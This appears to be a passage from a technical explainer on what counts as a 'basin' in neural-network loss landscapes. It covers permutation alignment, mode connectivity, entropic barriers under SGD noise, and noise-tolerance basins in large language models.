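On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20s of standard width, but the barrier shrank, eventually to zero, as the networks became wider. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between standard ResNet-50s by 67%. Either the algorithm fails to find good orderings of narrow networks, or those networks differ in ways that reordering cannot fix.

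Whether reordering removes the barrier depends on more than width. Ainsworth and colleagues list failures with VGG networks on MNIST and with small MNIST networks trained at unsuitable learning rates. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a theoretical study of two-layer networks, finds that the barrier after reordering can show double descent as width increases, falling, rising and then falling again.

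Weight matching also failed early in training, and the barrier that remained after matching shrank only gradually. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that linear connectivity emerges during training. Sharma and colleagues found that much of this failure occurred because the algorithm could not yet find good orderings that already existed. They computed one ordering at the end of two independent VGG-16 runs and applied it to earlier checkpoints. With this ordering, the error barrier between checkpoints from the same point in the two runs was only 3–8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without alignment. Weight matching applied directly to the checkpoints failed until about epoch 80. The algorithm relies on large weights, which appear later in training.

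Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that no reordering of hidden units can connect. The networks label a point (x₁, x₂) in a square as positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each has two hidden layers of two ReLU units. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and network B does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, and working through the weights shows that they compute the same function everywhere in the square, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), which is zero where the label is positive and below zero elsewhere.

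None of the four possible orderings gives a low-loss line. With the units in their given order, the network at the midpoint outputs −1 everywhere, so it labels every point negative. Reordering only swaps units within a layer, so it cannot move a test from one layer to another.

This refutes the claim that all good solutions form one basin after reordering, but not the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues set the weights by hand and SGD might rarely find such a pair. For networks of realistic width, the conjecture is also practically impossible to disprove by search, since a failed search may have missed the right ordering.

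### Why matching works

Matching hidden units does not bring two networks close enough together to explain the low loss barrier between them. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that weight matching reduced the distance between networks by only 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and by about 20% for a small network on MNIST. A second-order estimate from the slopes and Hessians at the endpoints gave a barrier of 2.96 for VGG-11, but the measured barrier was 0.035.

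They propose an explanation based on singular vectors, the input and output directions of a weight matrix. Each pair of directions has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. Independently trained networks had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers but different singular vectors. Reordering units cannot change the singular values, but it can change the vectors, and weight matching mainly aligned those with large singular values. These vectors have the most influence on a layer's output, so the average of the matched networks can behave like the originals even though matching leaves most of the distance between the two networks. This fits Yunis's finding that linearly connected siblings share a few top singular vectors.

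The small rise in accuracy near the ends of the line, which Kiss and colleagues call a BUMP ("brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak"), also depends on alignment. Without alignment, their very wide ResNet-20s lost an average of 0.07 percentage points of accuracy one-tenth of the way along the line. At standard or double width, where large barriers remain after alignment, the peak was negligible.

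The peak also depends on the exact direction toward the other network. Kiss and colleagues reversed the direction of movement for a random half of the weights, which kept each weight the same distance from its starting value, and the gain disappeared. So the other network, once aligned, contains information that improves the first, even when accuracy drops further along the line.

A larger peak does not mean that two networks are more firmly in the same basin. The gain was often larger at intermediate checkpoints than at the end of training. It grew to about 1.5 points when the researchers deleted 95% of the weights, which cut average accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%.

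### Matched pairs do not add up to one basin

Even if weight matching connects every pair of networks, they may not all fit into one basin, because each pair may need a different ordering of hidden units. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained five ResNet-20s, aligned four of them to the fifth, and measured the accuracy of random weighted averages of all five. On CIFAR-10, these averages were less accurate than the individual networks by 72 percentage points before alignment and 26 points after. An algorithm that aligned each network to all the others reduced the gap to 15 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap was still 41 points with this algorithm.

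Sharma and colleagues tested the same idea with three networks, A, B and C. They aligned A and B each to C, then measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. They interpret this as limited support for the strong claim in very wide networks. The remaining barrier may again be partly due to the algorithms.

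Alignment works better on easy tasks. When Ainsworth and colleagues jointly aligned five small MNIST networks, averaging their weights gave a network with 98.3% test accuracy, compared with 98.6% for the individual networks. Results also depend on the alignment method. The straight-through estimator lowers the barrier between one pair of networks without aligning their singular vectors, and Ito and colleagues found that it can be worse than weight matching for connecting three or more.

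The evidence so far mostly supports the weak claim, which concerns only pairs of networks and does not establish the single convex basin that the informal conjecture describes.

### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain attention layers that combine information from different positions in a text. Each layer has several attention heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each position attends to the others. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information passes between them.

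Reordering the heads leaves the layer's function unchanged, just as reordering hidden units does. But each head has a much larger symmetry of its own. Its attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ gives

(W_Q Uᵀ)(W_K U⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q Uᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

As with the query and key matrices, multiplying a head's value matrix by an invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse leaves the function unchanged, just as multiplying one weight by c and dividing another by c can. The invertible matrix for this pair can be chosen separately from the one for the queries and keys. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function and still be badly misaligned after the best reordering, because the spaces inside their heads may differ by a rotation or stretch.

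*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of this symmetry depends on how the model represents word order. Sinusoidal encodings add a position-dependent vector to the input and leave the symmetry of attention intact. Rotary encodings, which are common in current language models, insert a rotation between the queries and keys that depends on the distance between their positions. U then cancels only if it commutes with these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. Rotary encodings don't affect the freedom in the value and output matrices.

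In an attention layer with 12 heads of dimension 64, these transformations can move the weights in 2 × 12 × 64² = 98,304 independent directions without changing the function. Rotary encoding reduces the total to 49,920, because the query and key matrices of each head then contribute 64 directions instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues found experimentally that whether aligned transformers are linearly connected also depends on the encoding. Kiss and colleagues credit the first demonstration of linear connectivity between transformers to a 2025 paper by Theus and colleagues, which used a wider class of symmetries than permutations.

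### Each larger symmetry group gives a coarser basin

Allowing another transformation before the comparison can put more networks in the same basin, but it cannot separate networks that already share one. Each row of the table also includes the transformations from the rows above it. The number pairs are minima of the two-weight landscape (ab − 1)².

| Changes allowed before drawing the line | A pair that these changes newly connect |
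|---|---|
| Reordering units | The two orderings of the absolute-value network |
| Flipping signs | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Rescaling weights | (10, 1/10) and (1/10, 10) |
| Any change that preserves the function | Networks A and B in the counterexample |

Reordering hidden units can also matter when the path between minima may be curved. In linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices and at least two units per hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering can bring any two minima into the same connected piece. The minima of an l-layer network form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, which become one if networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are treated as the same.

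At the coarsest level, any two networks that compute the same function share a basin, wherever training left them. That may suit a study of what networks learn, but it discards much of the information about how they train. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its curvatures unchanged, and gradient descent on the same data changes the reordered network in the same way apart from the numbering. Rescaling preserves neither property, as the different curvatures at (1, 1) and (2, ½) show. Entezari and colleagues leave rescaling out of their conjecture for a related reason. SGD tends to favour particular, balanced scales but is equally likely to produce any ordering.

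### Aligning checkpoints across a late transition

Suppose a researcher compares checkpoints θ₁ and θ₂ from before and after a late transition. The best possible alignment can never raise the barrier, because leaving the units alone is one of the options:

min over π of B(θ₁, π(θ₂)) ≤ B(θ₁, θ₂)

If loss is low along the straight line between the two checkpoints without reordering their hidden units, they also share a basin under the aligned definition. If it is high, reordering might lower it.

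An algorithm that minimises weight distance may not find the ordering with the lowest barrier. It can also fail to find a good ordering when one exists, as happened with Sharma and colleagues' early checkpoints. A study of late transitions should therefore measure the barrier with and without alignment and keep the lower value.

Another option is to search for a low barrier directly. In *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022) temporarily replace each permutation with a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, so that gradient descent can adjust the matching to minimise the loss on the line between the two networks. They recommend sampling random points along the line, because minimising the loss only at the midpoint can leave peaks on either side.

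The permutation conjecture would not apply to grokking even if we could always find the best reordering of units. The conjecture is about typical solutions at the end of training, which have similar quality, and Ainsworth and colleagues define their barrier only for networks with roughly equal losses. A network that has memorised its training examples and one that has learned to generalise may both have low training loss, but reordering units cannot turn one function into the other. The conjecture does not imply that the loss stays low along the line between them.

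Sharma and colleagues' result for earlier checkpoints does not fill this gap either, because their single ordering connects two runs at the same moment in training. In a pair of grokking runs, such an ordering could connect the two memorising networks early on and the two generalising networks later, even if a high barrier separated the memorising and generalising checkpoints within each run.

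## Is any low-loss path enough?

The tests so far, with or without matching hidden units, check only a straight line. The third definition allows any continuous path. Two networks are in the same basin at threshold T if some path between them stays inside the low-loss region

S_T = {θ : L(θ) ≤ T}

A basin is then one connected piece of S_T. Researchers call the existence of low-loss paths between well-trained networks, or "modes", mode connectivity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, lists it among the features relatively distinctive of deep networks.

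### Basins merge as the threshold rises

This relation is transitive, unlike the straight-line test at a fixed tolerance. If one path in S_T joins A to B and another joins B to C, the two together join A to C within S_T. Every network in S_T therefore belongs to exactly one basin.

Let H(A, B) be the lowest possible peak on any path from A to B. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, point out that joining paths end to end gives

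H(A, C) ≤ max{H(A, B), H(B, C)}

Suppose four networks, A, B, C and D, each have a loss of 0.01, with H(A, B) = 0.05, H(C, D) = 0.2 and H(B, C) = 1. The inequality then implies that every path from A or B to C or D reaches a loss of at least 1.

| Threshold T | Basins |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | A; B; C; D |
| 0.1 | A and B; C; D |
| 0.5 | A and B; C and D |
| 1 | A, B, C and D |

Raising the threshold T can merge basins but never split one. It can also add a new basin when T reaches the loss at a higher minimum. Any two networks share a basin if T is high enough, so "same basin" means little under this definition without a stated threshold.

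### How to find a path

No one can check every path through a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers start with a straight line between two trained networks and bend it. Draxler and colleagues used AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), a method from molecular physics that represents the path as a chain of parameter vectors called pivots, with the two networks fixed at the ends.

In the original mechanical picture, springs of stiffness k join neighbouring pivots, and gradient descent minimises the total loss at the pivots plus the energy of the springs:

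E = Σ L(pᵢ) + ½k Σ ‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖²

If the springs are too weak, the pivots slide away from high ground and leave the peak poorly sampled. If they are too stiff, they pull the path straight and cut corners through hills. "Nudging" solves this by letting the loss move pivots only at right angles to the path and the springs move them only along it. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked across landscapes, so they dropped the spring force and spaced the pivots out again at every step. Their procedure was:

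1. Place a few pivots at equal intervals along the straight line.
2. Move each pivot downhill at right angles to the path, re-spacing the pivots each time.
3. After a thousand or more steps, measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours, and add a pivot where it rises well above the value expected from the two neighbours.
4. Repeat for 14 cycles.

Low-loss paths can be joined end to end, so not every pair of networks needs its own search. For ten networks, nine paths from one network to the others give an upper bound on H for all 45 pairs. If one path has high loss, a detour through a third network can replace it.

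Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently found a simpler method. They fix the shape of the path in advance and train a single control point c. One of their shapes is the quadratic Bézier curve between the trained networks θ₁ and θ₂:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)c + t²θ₂

Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network φ(t), and moves c to reduce it. The researchers also used a path made of two straight segments that meet at a trained bend. Both versions minimise the average loss along the path, so a narrow peak could remain, and the researchers have to measure the maximum loss afterwards.

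The two-weight landscape (ab − 1)² shows how little a path may need to bend to keep the loss low. The loss never exceeds 0.00025 on a Bézier curve from (2, ½) to (½, 2) with its control point at (¾, ¾), but it reaches 0.316 on the straight line between the same endpoints.

### The results of 2018

Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each type from different random initialisations and connected them with AutoNEB. The table gives averages, and the number after each arrow is the highest value on the path.

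| Network | Images | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 → 0.638 | 21.4% → 23.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 → 0.032 | 8.5% → 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 → 0.0046 | 5.6% → 6.0% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 → 0.298 | 30.3% → 32.4% |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 → 0.022 | 23.7% → 24.6% |

"Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape" concludes that deep networks have essentially no barriers between them. This is fair relative to an untrained network, whose loss on CIFAR-100 is about 4.6. But the loss of the ResNet-56s rose about sevenfold along the path. These paths would connect a typical pair at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

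Garipov and colleagues' curves were flatter relative to the endpoints. For two ResNet-164s trained on CIFAR-100, the training loss, including a penalty on large weights, was 0.08 at the endpoints. It reached 5.53 on the straight line between them but only 0.098 on the Bézier curve. Test error rose from 24.4% to 26.1% along the curve.

A flat path would be less interesting if the networks along it all computed the same function with rescaled weights. Garipov and colleagues tested this by combining the predictions of 50 networks along a two-segment path. This gave an error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for combining only the two endpoints, so the networks along the path made usefully different predictions.

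Low training loss does not guarantee that every network on the path performs well on new data. On a two-segment path between Wide ResNets, training loss never exceeded 0.037, about the same as at the endpoints. But test error rose from 4.6% at the endpoints to 10.4% at one point on the path.

### Transformers, generators and physics

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, connected pairs of small GPT-2 language models (transformers with about 30 million parameters). They aligned each pair's attention heads, hidden units and internal coordinates, then trained a bend in the path between the two models. They measured the barrier as the rise in validation loss above the line joining the endpoint losses. Across five text datasets, the average barrier after alignment was between 0.18 and 0.45 on the straight path and at most 0.06 on the path with the bend.

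This evidence combines two definitions of a basin. The path runs from one model to an aligned copy of the other, so it does not show that the two original parameter vectors lie in the same connected low-loss region.

Zhang and colleagues also compared optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. In slightly larger GPT-2 models, the evaluation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution. In the layer they examined, the weight matrix's stable rank, roughly the number of directions it amplifies strongly, rose from 61 to 140 along this path. The stable rank stayed largely unchanged along paths between models trained with the same optimizer.

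Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*) connected one pair of DDPMs, which generate images by removing noise, and one pair of NanoCLIPs, which match images to captions. Their method moves a few layers slightly towards the target network, restores the spread of the weights in each layer, retrains until the loss is low again, and repeats. Training loss along the paths stayed below 0.04 for the DDPMs and 0.09 for the NanoCLIPs. The DDPM path stopped just short of its target, but the loss reached only 0.038 on the straight line across the remaining gap. Networks in the middle of the DDPM path generally produced worse images than the endpoints, despite having about the same training loss.

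Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting a dataset. They trained two networks on a one-dimensional problem for each of two ways to write the loss. The loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line between each pair of solutions but stayed flat along a trained Bézier curve, so they concluded that the solutions "lie in the same basin". Under the straight-line definition, the barrier means that the solutions are in different basins.

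### A theorem for wide networks

Zhang and colleagues prove that low-loss paths always exist in some sufficiently wide networks. Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that can fit the training data exactly. Each unit has an activation pattern, the list of training inputs for which its incoming signal is at least zero. Let P be the number of patterns possible for the given inputs. If the hidden layer has at least 4P units, all the zero-loss solutions within a certain limit on weight size form one connected set. Muon's weight decay imposes this limit when training converges.

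The proof first gradually merges units that have the same activation pattern and the same sign of outgoing weight, which leaves the network's output on the training data unchanged. Once no more units can merge, at most 2P are active and at least half the layer is idle. This leaves room to fade in the units of a second solution while fading out those of the first. Both solutions fit the data exactly, so every weighted average of their outputs does too.

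The required width can be enormous. For 100 training inputs in general position, with two coordinates each, there are about 200 patterns, so the theorem requires about 800 units. With ten coordinates each, it requires about 15 trillion. Much narrower networks may also be connected, but this theorem does not prove it. A similar result holds for AdamW, where the required width depends on the data and the weight limit.

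For networks with only two hidden units, Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which the solutions allowed by AdamW's limit and those allowed by Muon's lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set. With squared error, every path between the two groups reaches a loss of at least ½.

Even in a wide network, connectivity can depend on which paths are allowed. All the zero-loss solutions may be connected, but strong weight decay can limit the weights so that the AdamW and Muon solution sets are disjoint. A path between the two sets must then pass through solutions that break both optimizers' limits.

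### What searches cannot settle

A failed search does not prove that two networks lie in different basins. AutoNEB gives only an upper bound on H, because it can get stuck on a bad path. When Yao and colleagues tried it on their NanoCLIP pair, the training loss on the path reached 6.69, but their own method found a path between the same networks where the loss stayed below 0.09. Proving separation requires an argument about all possible paths, like the one for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight landscape.

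Successful searches show that the tested networks are connected, but not that the whole low-loss region is. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that this region forms "one single connected component", but their evidence is ten networks of each type. If one training run in four ended in a different piece, all ten runs would still land in the main piece about 6% of the time. A single pair, as in the DDPM and physics experiments, is much weaker evidence, because half of all pairs would be connected even if training were equally likely to end in either of two separate pieces. Neither kind of experiment samples parts of the low-loss region that training rarely reaches.

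### Transitions under changing regularisation

Some abrupt changes in trained networks might seem to contradict this picture of connected solutions. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST with a penalty on large weights:

L_β(θ) = E(θ) + β‖θ‖²

Here E is the ordinary cross-entropy error, and β is the regularisation strength. They raised β in small steps and trained the network to convergence at each step. The error jumped at five main values of β, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks that started from different minima gave indistinguishable curves.

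This experiment varies the regularisation strength, β, rather than training time. Each value of β defines a different landscape, so the jumps are changes in the solution from one landscape to the next. Ersoy and colleagues leave open how this sequence of solutions relates to the path of an ordinary training run.

They call the regimes between the jumps "accuracy basins" and attribute the jumps to concave stretches of E, where the curve bends downwards. But a concave stretch need not be a barrier. Suppose that as the weights grow from zero, the error falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, without ever rising. Adding the penalty can still create two minima, one on each side of the steep part, and a small change in β can switch which one is lower. Such a jump therefore does not show that the low-error region is disconnected.

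In the same experiment, the researchers also found paths between independently trained networks along which the error stayed low and nearly constant. To do this, they replaced the penalty with β‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ_ref is the parameters of another trained network, so that raising β pulled the first network towards it.

### A training run is itself a path

We may not need to search for a path between checkpoints from before and after a late transition, because training has already traced one. If the loss never rises above T along that path, the path stays inside S_T, so the two checkpoints lie in the same basin at T. This is true even if the network's behaviour changes greatly between them or the loss is high on the straight line connecting them.

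For gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, the loss can never rise:

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0

If we then set T to the loss at the earlier checkpoint, every later checkpoint is in the same connected piece, so even an abrupt transition doesn't move the network to a different basin at that threshold.

A low-loss path between checkpoints from before and after a transition is more informative when the loss was already low before the transition. If a network already fits its training examples, as in grokking, the loss threshold T can be very low. If the transition is a large drop in loss, T has to be high enough to include the earlier checkpoint, and many unrelated networks may lie in the same region. In Draxler and colleagues' ResNet-20 runs on CIFAR-10, the loss first fell below the highest loss on the paths between the trained networks at about epoch 104 of 136. With T set at that level,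 earlier checkpoints are not in any basin because their loss is too high.

The choice of loss also matters. In grokking, the memorising network has low training loss but high test loss, so it lies outside any region of low test loss. With weight decay, training minimises the training loss plus a penalty, so the training loss alone can rise while the total falls.

The loss can also spike during real training. If two checkpoints have a loss of 0.01 but the loss reaches 0.5 between them, the run connects them only at thresholds of 0.5 or more. They may still share a basin at a lower threshold, but showing this requires another path. Training logs can miss spikes or exaggerate them, since they often record the loss on the current batch instead of the whole training set.

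A real training run is also a sequence of separate points, and a straight segment between two of them can cross a barrier that doesn't appear in the recorded losses. In the landscape (ab − 1)², suppose a run starts at (1.2, 1.2), where the loss is 0.19, and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 2.1. It lands near (−1.02, −1.02), where the loss is about 0.001. The recorded loss falls, but the run has jumped between two low-loss regions that are disconnected at every loss threshold below 1.

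This learning rate is more than four times the largest stable one at (1, 1). If the curvature along a full-batch gradient step is at most h and the learning rate is no more than 2/h, the loss on the segment cannot rise above its starting value. Small-batch steps have no such guarantee, because they do not follow the gradient of the full loss, but the loss between steps can be measured directly. Yao and colleagues measured it at 20 points between each pair of consecutive networks on their NanoCLIP path, and the maximum rose by less than 5.3%. The same check on an ordinary run would show whether its steps form a low-loss path.

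## Is a basin the region that noise cannot push a network out of?

Low-loss paths connect independently trained networks, but a network that has settled near a minimum usually stays there, even though the noise of small-batch training keeps disturbing its weights. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab argue that curvature holds it in place. The loss can stay constant along a path while the curvature around the path increases, and noise pushes the network away from the more sharply curved stretch, which they call an entropic barrier. This suggests another definition of a basin, as the region that a network is very unlikely to leave when it trains with a given amount of noise.

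### How noise turns curvature into a force

Consider a landscape with two weights, x and y, and the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

where g(y) is always positive. The loss is zero all along the line x = 0, so the valley floor is perfectly flat. Across the valley, the loss rises like a parabola with curvature g(y), so the valley is narrow where g is large.

Now let the weights follow gradient descent with random kicks that are equally strong in every direction. The temperature T measures the strength of the kicks. In small-batch training, it is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The force along the valley then follows in four steps:

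1. The slope of the loss in the y direction is ½ g′(y)x². This is zero on the valley floor, but the noise keeps moving x away from zero.
2. If x settles much faster than y changes, x² has an average value of T/g(y).
3. The average force along the valley is therefore −½ T g′(y)/g(y).
4. A loss of ½ T ln g(y) would produce the same force.

So y moves as if it had the effective loss

V_eff(y) = ½ T ln g(y)

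Di Carlo and colleagues give T ln g(y) because they omit the ½ from the slope in step 1. A separate calculation confirms that the ½ is needed. In the long run, the density of a system with this kind of noise is proportional to exp(−V/T). Integrating over x gives √(2πT/g(y)), so the density along the valley is proportional to 1/√g(y), which equals exp(−V_eff/T) only if V_eff includes the ½. The omission does not change the direction of the force or affect the experiments, but it squares the predicted odds.

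The factors for separate stiff directions multiply. If the curvature rises fourfold in each of 20 directions, each one halves the density, so the density falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. In general, the density is proportional to 1/√(det H), with the determinant taken over the stiff directions. Without the square root, the factor in this example would be 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The volume of a bowl is also proportional to 1/√(det H), and noise favours the wide parts of a valley because they contain more low-loss points.

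Noise can hold a network at a higher loss. In the example with 20 directions, the effective loss rises by ½ × 20 × ln 4 × T, or about 13.9T, from the wide part to the narrow part. A network would therefore tend to stay in the wide part even if the loss were 10T lower in the narrow part.

A zero-loss path need not have an entropic barrier. In the two-weight landscape (ab − 1)², the trough is about 50 times more sharply curved at (10, 1/10) than at (1, 1), so the density is about seven times lower at (10, 1/10). Noise therefore pushes networks at (10, 1/10) and (1/10, 10) towards each other along the trough, even though the straight line between them crosses a high loss barrier.

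### Curvature on the paths between trained networks

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, joined them with AutoNEB, and looked for entropic barriers along the paths. The loss dropped between the first two pivots of a path and then stayed roughly constant. But the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues) kept rising towards the interior of the path. On one path they also estimated the leading eigenvalues, and all of them shifted upwards. The number of rising eigenvalues matters because a fourfold rise in just one would only halve the density.

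To measure the force, they placed networks at various points on this path and continued training. Ordinary SGD moved the networks off the path, so they returned each network to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, which takes several noisy steps to build up. The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from that end took longer. Their loss rose on the last stretch.

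Smaller batches and larger learning rates both made the return faster, even when the researchers measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and SGD with momentum both responded more strongly to the curvature than plain SGD did.

The return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size, which is faster than the simple model predicts. Since T is inversely proportional to batch size, the return time should have grown only in proportion to batch size. One possible reason is that the networks in this test started at the second pivot and had to climb to the endpoint. With large batches, the noise may have been barely strong enough to overcome the slope.

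These experiments are good evidence of a force, but they do not measure how long an unconstrained network would take to cross. Di Carlo and colleagues call crossing "effectively forbidden", meaning extremely unlikely rather than impossible. They also warn that many low-loss paths exist and that their search favours some of them, although straight lines between siblings gave similar curvature profiles. AutoNEB selects paths for low loss, not low curvature, so it could miss a wider route.

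Di Carlo and colleagues used the sibling test to find when these barriers matter. They forked ResNet-20s at different epochs and measured the loss and the largest eigenvalue, a measure of curvature, along the line between the finished siblings. They then compared the highest value of each with its lowest. The loss varied more than the curvature after early forks, but less after later ones. The curvature bump thus persisted to later forks than the loss barrier did. ResNet-110s trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

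Siblings in one linear basin may therefore still have an entropic barrier between them. It is hard to tell how strongly this barrier confines them, because the largest eigenvalue describes the curvature in only one direction, and a ratio of losses can't be compared directly with a ratio of curvatures.

### Noise along a set of exact minima

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the idealised case in which a network starts at exactly zero loss. Its weights X follow the Langevin equation

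dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss, dB stands for random kicks of equal strength in all directions, and 1/β plays the role of the learning rate. As β grows, the network can no longer move far from the zero-loss set, but it can still move along it.

Larsson divides this set into strata according to how degenerate the minima are, and finds that the motion is strongly biased towards the more degenerate strata. For example, the loss V(u, w) = u⁴w² is zero on both axes. On the u-axis, the curvature across the valley is 2u⁴, so the valley widens towards the origin. The density along this axis is proportional to 1/u², as the formula 1/√g predicts with the ½ included. Larsson argues heuristically that a network starting on the u-axis reaches the origin, moves onto the w-axis and stays there forever.

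All these minima belong to one connected piece of the low-loss region at every threshold, but noise moves the network between them in only one direction. If "same basin" means that noise can carry a network from one minimum to another, whether two minima share a basin can depend on which one the network starts from.

The result requires the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires the noise to be equally strong in all directions. Larsson proves only that the mathematical forms describing motion within each stratum converge. He leaves open whether the noisy process itself converges to the motion he describes, and how to join the motions on different strata into one process.

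In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) had already proved convergence in a simpler setting, while allowing other kinds of noise. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere. Under this assumption, SGD with a small learning rate η slides along the surface over about 1/η² steps. They say that jumping between basins should take much longer, at least on the order of exp(1/η) steps. With η = 0.01 and constants ignored, the slide takes 10,000 steps and the jump about 3 × 10⁴³.

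Li and colleagues also work out the case of label noise, in which each step randomly alters the correct answer. The kicks are then strongest in the stiff directions and absent along the flat ones. In the valley ½ g(y)x², the average of x² is the same at every y, so the effective loss is proportional to g(y) rather than to its logarithm. Because nothing kicks the network along the valley, in the limit it moves only towards lower curvature. On this timescale, it cannot cross a rise in curvature that it would be merely unlikely to cross if the kicks were equal in all directions.

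Real SGD noise also tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves sharply. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this usually strengthens the preference for flat regions, but uneven label noise can reverse it. The simple model, which assumes equally strong noise in every direction, therefore helps explain the mechanism but doesn't reliably predict how likely a real run is to end up in a flat region.

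### Noise added to a finished language model

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also define a basin by its tolerance to noise, but they add the noise to a finished model's weights. Let S(θ) be the model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. The model has a σ-basin if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ

where each entry of ε is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, E is the average over this noise, and τ is the drop in score that the researchers allow.

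They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to 0.0015. The coding score declined more gradually, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.45 at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006.

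Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's. The exact widths are uncertain because Chen and colleagues give σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin in one place and 0.03 in another, for what appears to be the same test.

The edge of the basin also depends on how performance is measured. When Chen and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the correct text, the landscape was smooth and had no such edge. Scoring each answer as right or wrong therefore helps produce the basin, but they argue that it is not the whole explanation, because the wording of the answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

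A network that tolerates random noise may not tolerate a step in the most harmful direction. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B a distance of about 251 in parameter space, but when the researchers searched for the worst direction, even a small step destroyed every capability they tested. They also prove a lower bound on the average score under noise after any change to the weights, but the bound is useful only for changes up to a distance of about 0.01.

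Each capability can also have its own basin. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the direction that training on insecure code would move them, and separately in the direction for secure code. The model's safety score collapsed after a much shorter distance in the insecure-code direction, but its general knowledge survived about equally far in both. A model can therefore leave its safety basin while remaining in its general-knowledge basin.

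A σ-basin describes how much random change to its weights a model can tolerate with no further training to pull them back, while an entropic barrier concerns where noisy training takes the weights. A model could have a wide σ-basin and still leave it quickly during fine-tuning, because the gradient does not point in a random direction.

### The same change can be an escape in one run and not in another

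If a basin is a region that training noise is unlikely to push a network out of, its boundary depends on how long the network trains. Suppose a network crosses a barrier once every 10 million steps on average, at random times. A run of 100,000 steps has about a 1% chance of crossing, so the two sides of the barrier count as separate basins. Over a run of 100 million steps, a crossing is almost certain, and the two sides no longer count as separate.

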